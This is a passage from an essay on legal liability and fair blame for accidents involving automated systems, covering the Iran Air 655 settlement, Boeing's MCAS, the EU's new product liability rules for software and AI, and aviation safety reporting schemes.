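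The families could not sue at the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states. Iran sued there in May 1989, alleging breaches of two aviation treaties. The United States had already offered payments to the families on humanitarian grounds. U.S. laws on military claims did not cover combat, but a standing fund could pay to settle actual or imminent lawsuits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989). Iran's suit therefore gave the administration a legal way to pay.

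The United States and Iran settled in February 1996. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* gives the total as $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim, and the rest settled unrelated claims between the two countries. The United States expressed "deep regret", and the agreement states that it sets no legal precedent. Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* notes that the payment was ex gratia, meaning the United States paid without accepting a legal duty to do so. No court decided whether shooting down the airliner broke international law.

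### What each route has to prove

| Route | What someone must show | Where automation makes proof hard |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline of an operator | The person broke a rule or fell below the expected standard | Without recordings, nobody can tell what the display showed |
| Command responsibility for crimes | Subordinates committed crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Firing on a false label is usually a mistake, not a crime |
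| Product liability | A defect, damage and a causal link | A software fault may leave no trace, and the maker holds the code |
| Corporate crime | The company committed an offence, often through someone's carelessness or intent | Many employees each know part of the problem |
| State responsibility | The act was the state's and broke an international obligation | The state controls the data needed to judge its mistake |

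Command responsibility is the weakest of these routes for accidents, because a commander is liable under it only if a subordinate committed a crime. Superiors can still discipline the commander for carelessness.

Corporate prosecutions can fail because knowledge is scattered among employees. Mark Forkner's lawyers, for example, said that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed. Italy has tried to avoid the problem of proving causation. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, since 30 September 2026 it has been a crime there to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if this endangers life or safety. Companies can also be liable, and prosecutors apparently do not have to show that the omission killed anyone. But the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the new offence may apply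 to few cases before then.

A court may be able to infer negligence even if nobody can establish why a machine failed. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) considers applying the doctrine that allows this, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), to crashes of automated vehicles. The 1968 ruling against American Airlines similarly required the airline to explain the malfunction. The doctrine is more useful when a machine plainly malfunctioned than when it worked as designed and left the pilots to handle an emergency, as on flight 447.

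### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for injured people to claim against manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, though some summaries still give 9 December, which was the date in the text before an official correction. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was at fault.

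Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the main changes for software:

- Software counts as a product even if the supplier runs it as a cloud service, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.
- A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own update caused the defect, or if it failed to supply a necessary safety update.
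- Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. If a defendant refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut this.
- The rules exclude free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

A claimant must first offer enough evidence to make the claim plausible, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Even so, these rules are much better than the English presumption that a computer was working properly. They would have helped the Therac-25's patients more than the subpostmasters, because they cover injury, including recognised psychological harm, but probably not a false debt by itself.

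The new directive covers manufacturers and sellers, not a hospital or airline that uses a sound product badly. Claims against users generally still depend on national law and proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing. The new directive might not cover harm caused by a product during testing, because the product may not yet be on the market or in service. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagreed in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn proposal.

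Member states are also moving at different speeds. Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, although it said it would meet the deadline. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed a similar change for software, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

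### A test of fair blame

Whether someone is legally liable is a different question from whether it is fair to blame them. Elish's comparison of accidents suggests a test for fair blame, though she does not offer a formal one. The Therac-25's operators could learn of an overdose only from the patient's pain. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. Bainbridge and Hawley add that people need time and training. It is therefore fair to blame someone to the extent that they had the information, time, training and authority to act otherwise.

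| Who | Information | Time | Training or expertise | Authority | Fair blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | A false missile label and no wider air picture | One minute | Trained to trust the system | Could hold fire | Little |
| Commander: Rogers of the Vincennes | False reports, but the right altitude on nearby consoles | Under a minute to decide, much longer to organise the watch | Trained for combat, with too little preparation for airliners | Could hold fire and choose his watch | Some, mainly for how he organised the watch |
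| Manufacturer: Boeing | Knew that MCAS used one sensor and that a test pilot had reacted slowly | Years | Ample | Could change the design | Heavy |
| Certifier: the FAA | Fragmented documents, then its own estimate of 15 more crashes | Years, then months | Knew too little about MCAS | Could ground the aircraft | Considerable, especially after the first crash |

Ignorance should not excuse people who could easily have learned more. Rogers had weakened his own watch team, and the FAA had delegated much of the work that would have taught it about MCAS. If an operator lacked what they needed, we should ask who was responsible for providing it. For the Patriot crew, that was the Army, which had trained and equipped them.

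Investigators apply any such test after the event, when the right answer looks obvious. They could guard against this by putting other crews with the same training through the same events in a simulator. If 15 of 20 crews also fired, the individual's carelessness would be a poor explanation.

### Would excusing operators make them careless?

Operators who expect their training or displays to excuse them may check less. Reinhardt's first reason for keeping liability out of combat was based on the assumption that liability makes people more careful. This objection to excusing operators is stronger for weapons than for airliners. An airline pilot who ignores a warning may die with the passengers, whereas a missile crew who shoot down a friendly jet are in no danger from their mistake, and fear for their own lives pushes them to fire.

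Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, so reckless pilots can still be punished. Reports from many crews can reveal a badly designed control before it causes a fatal accident, but crews are less likely to send them if they expect to lose their licences.

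Fear of blame can also make people behave more dangerously. The RAF heard that it had led pilots to stay too long in failing aircraft. It also led some subpostmasters to hide shortfalls that might have helped expose Horizon's faults.

Reporting helps only if somebody acts on the reports. Air France crews had reported icing before flight 447, to little effect. In such cases it is better to hold organisations liable, because they have months to respond and can change the equipment or the training.

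Reporting systems also do nothing for the victims, who need compensation whether or not anyone was careless. The 1996 settlement shows that a government can pay families without first blaming a sailor, but the relatives of those aboard flight 655 waited more than seven years for it.
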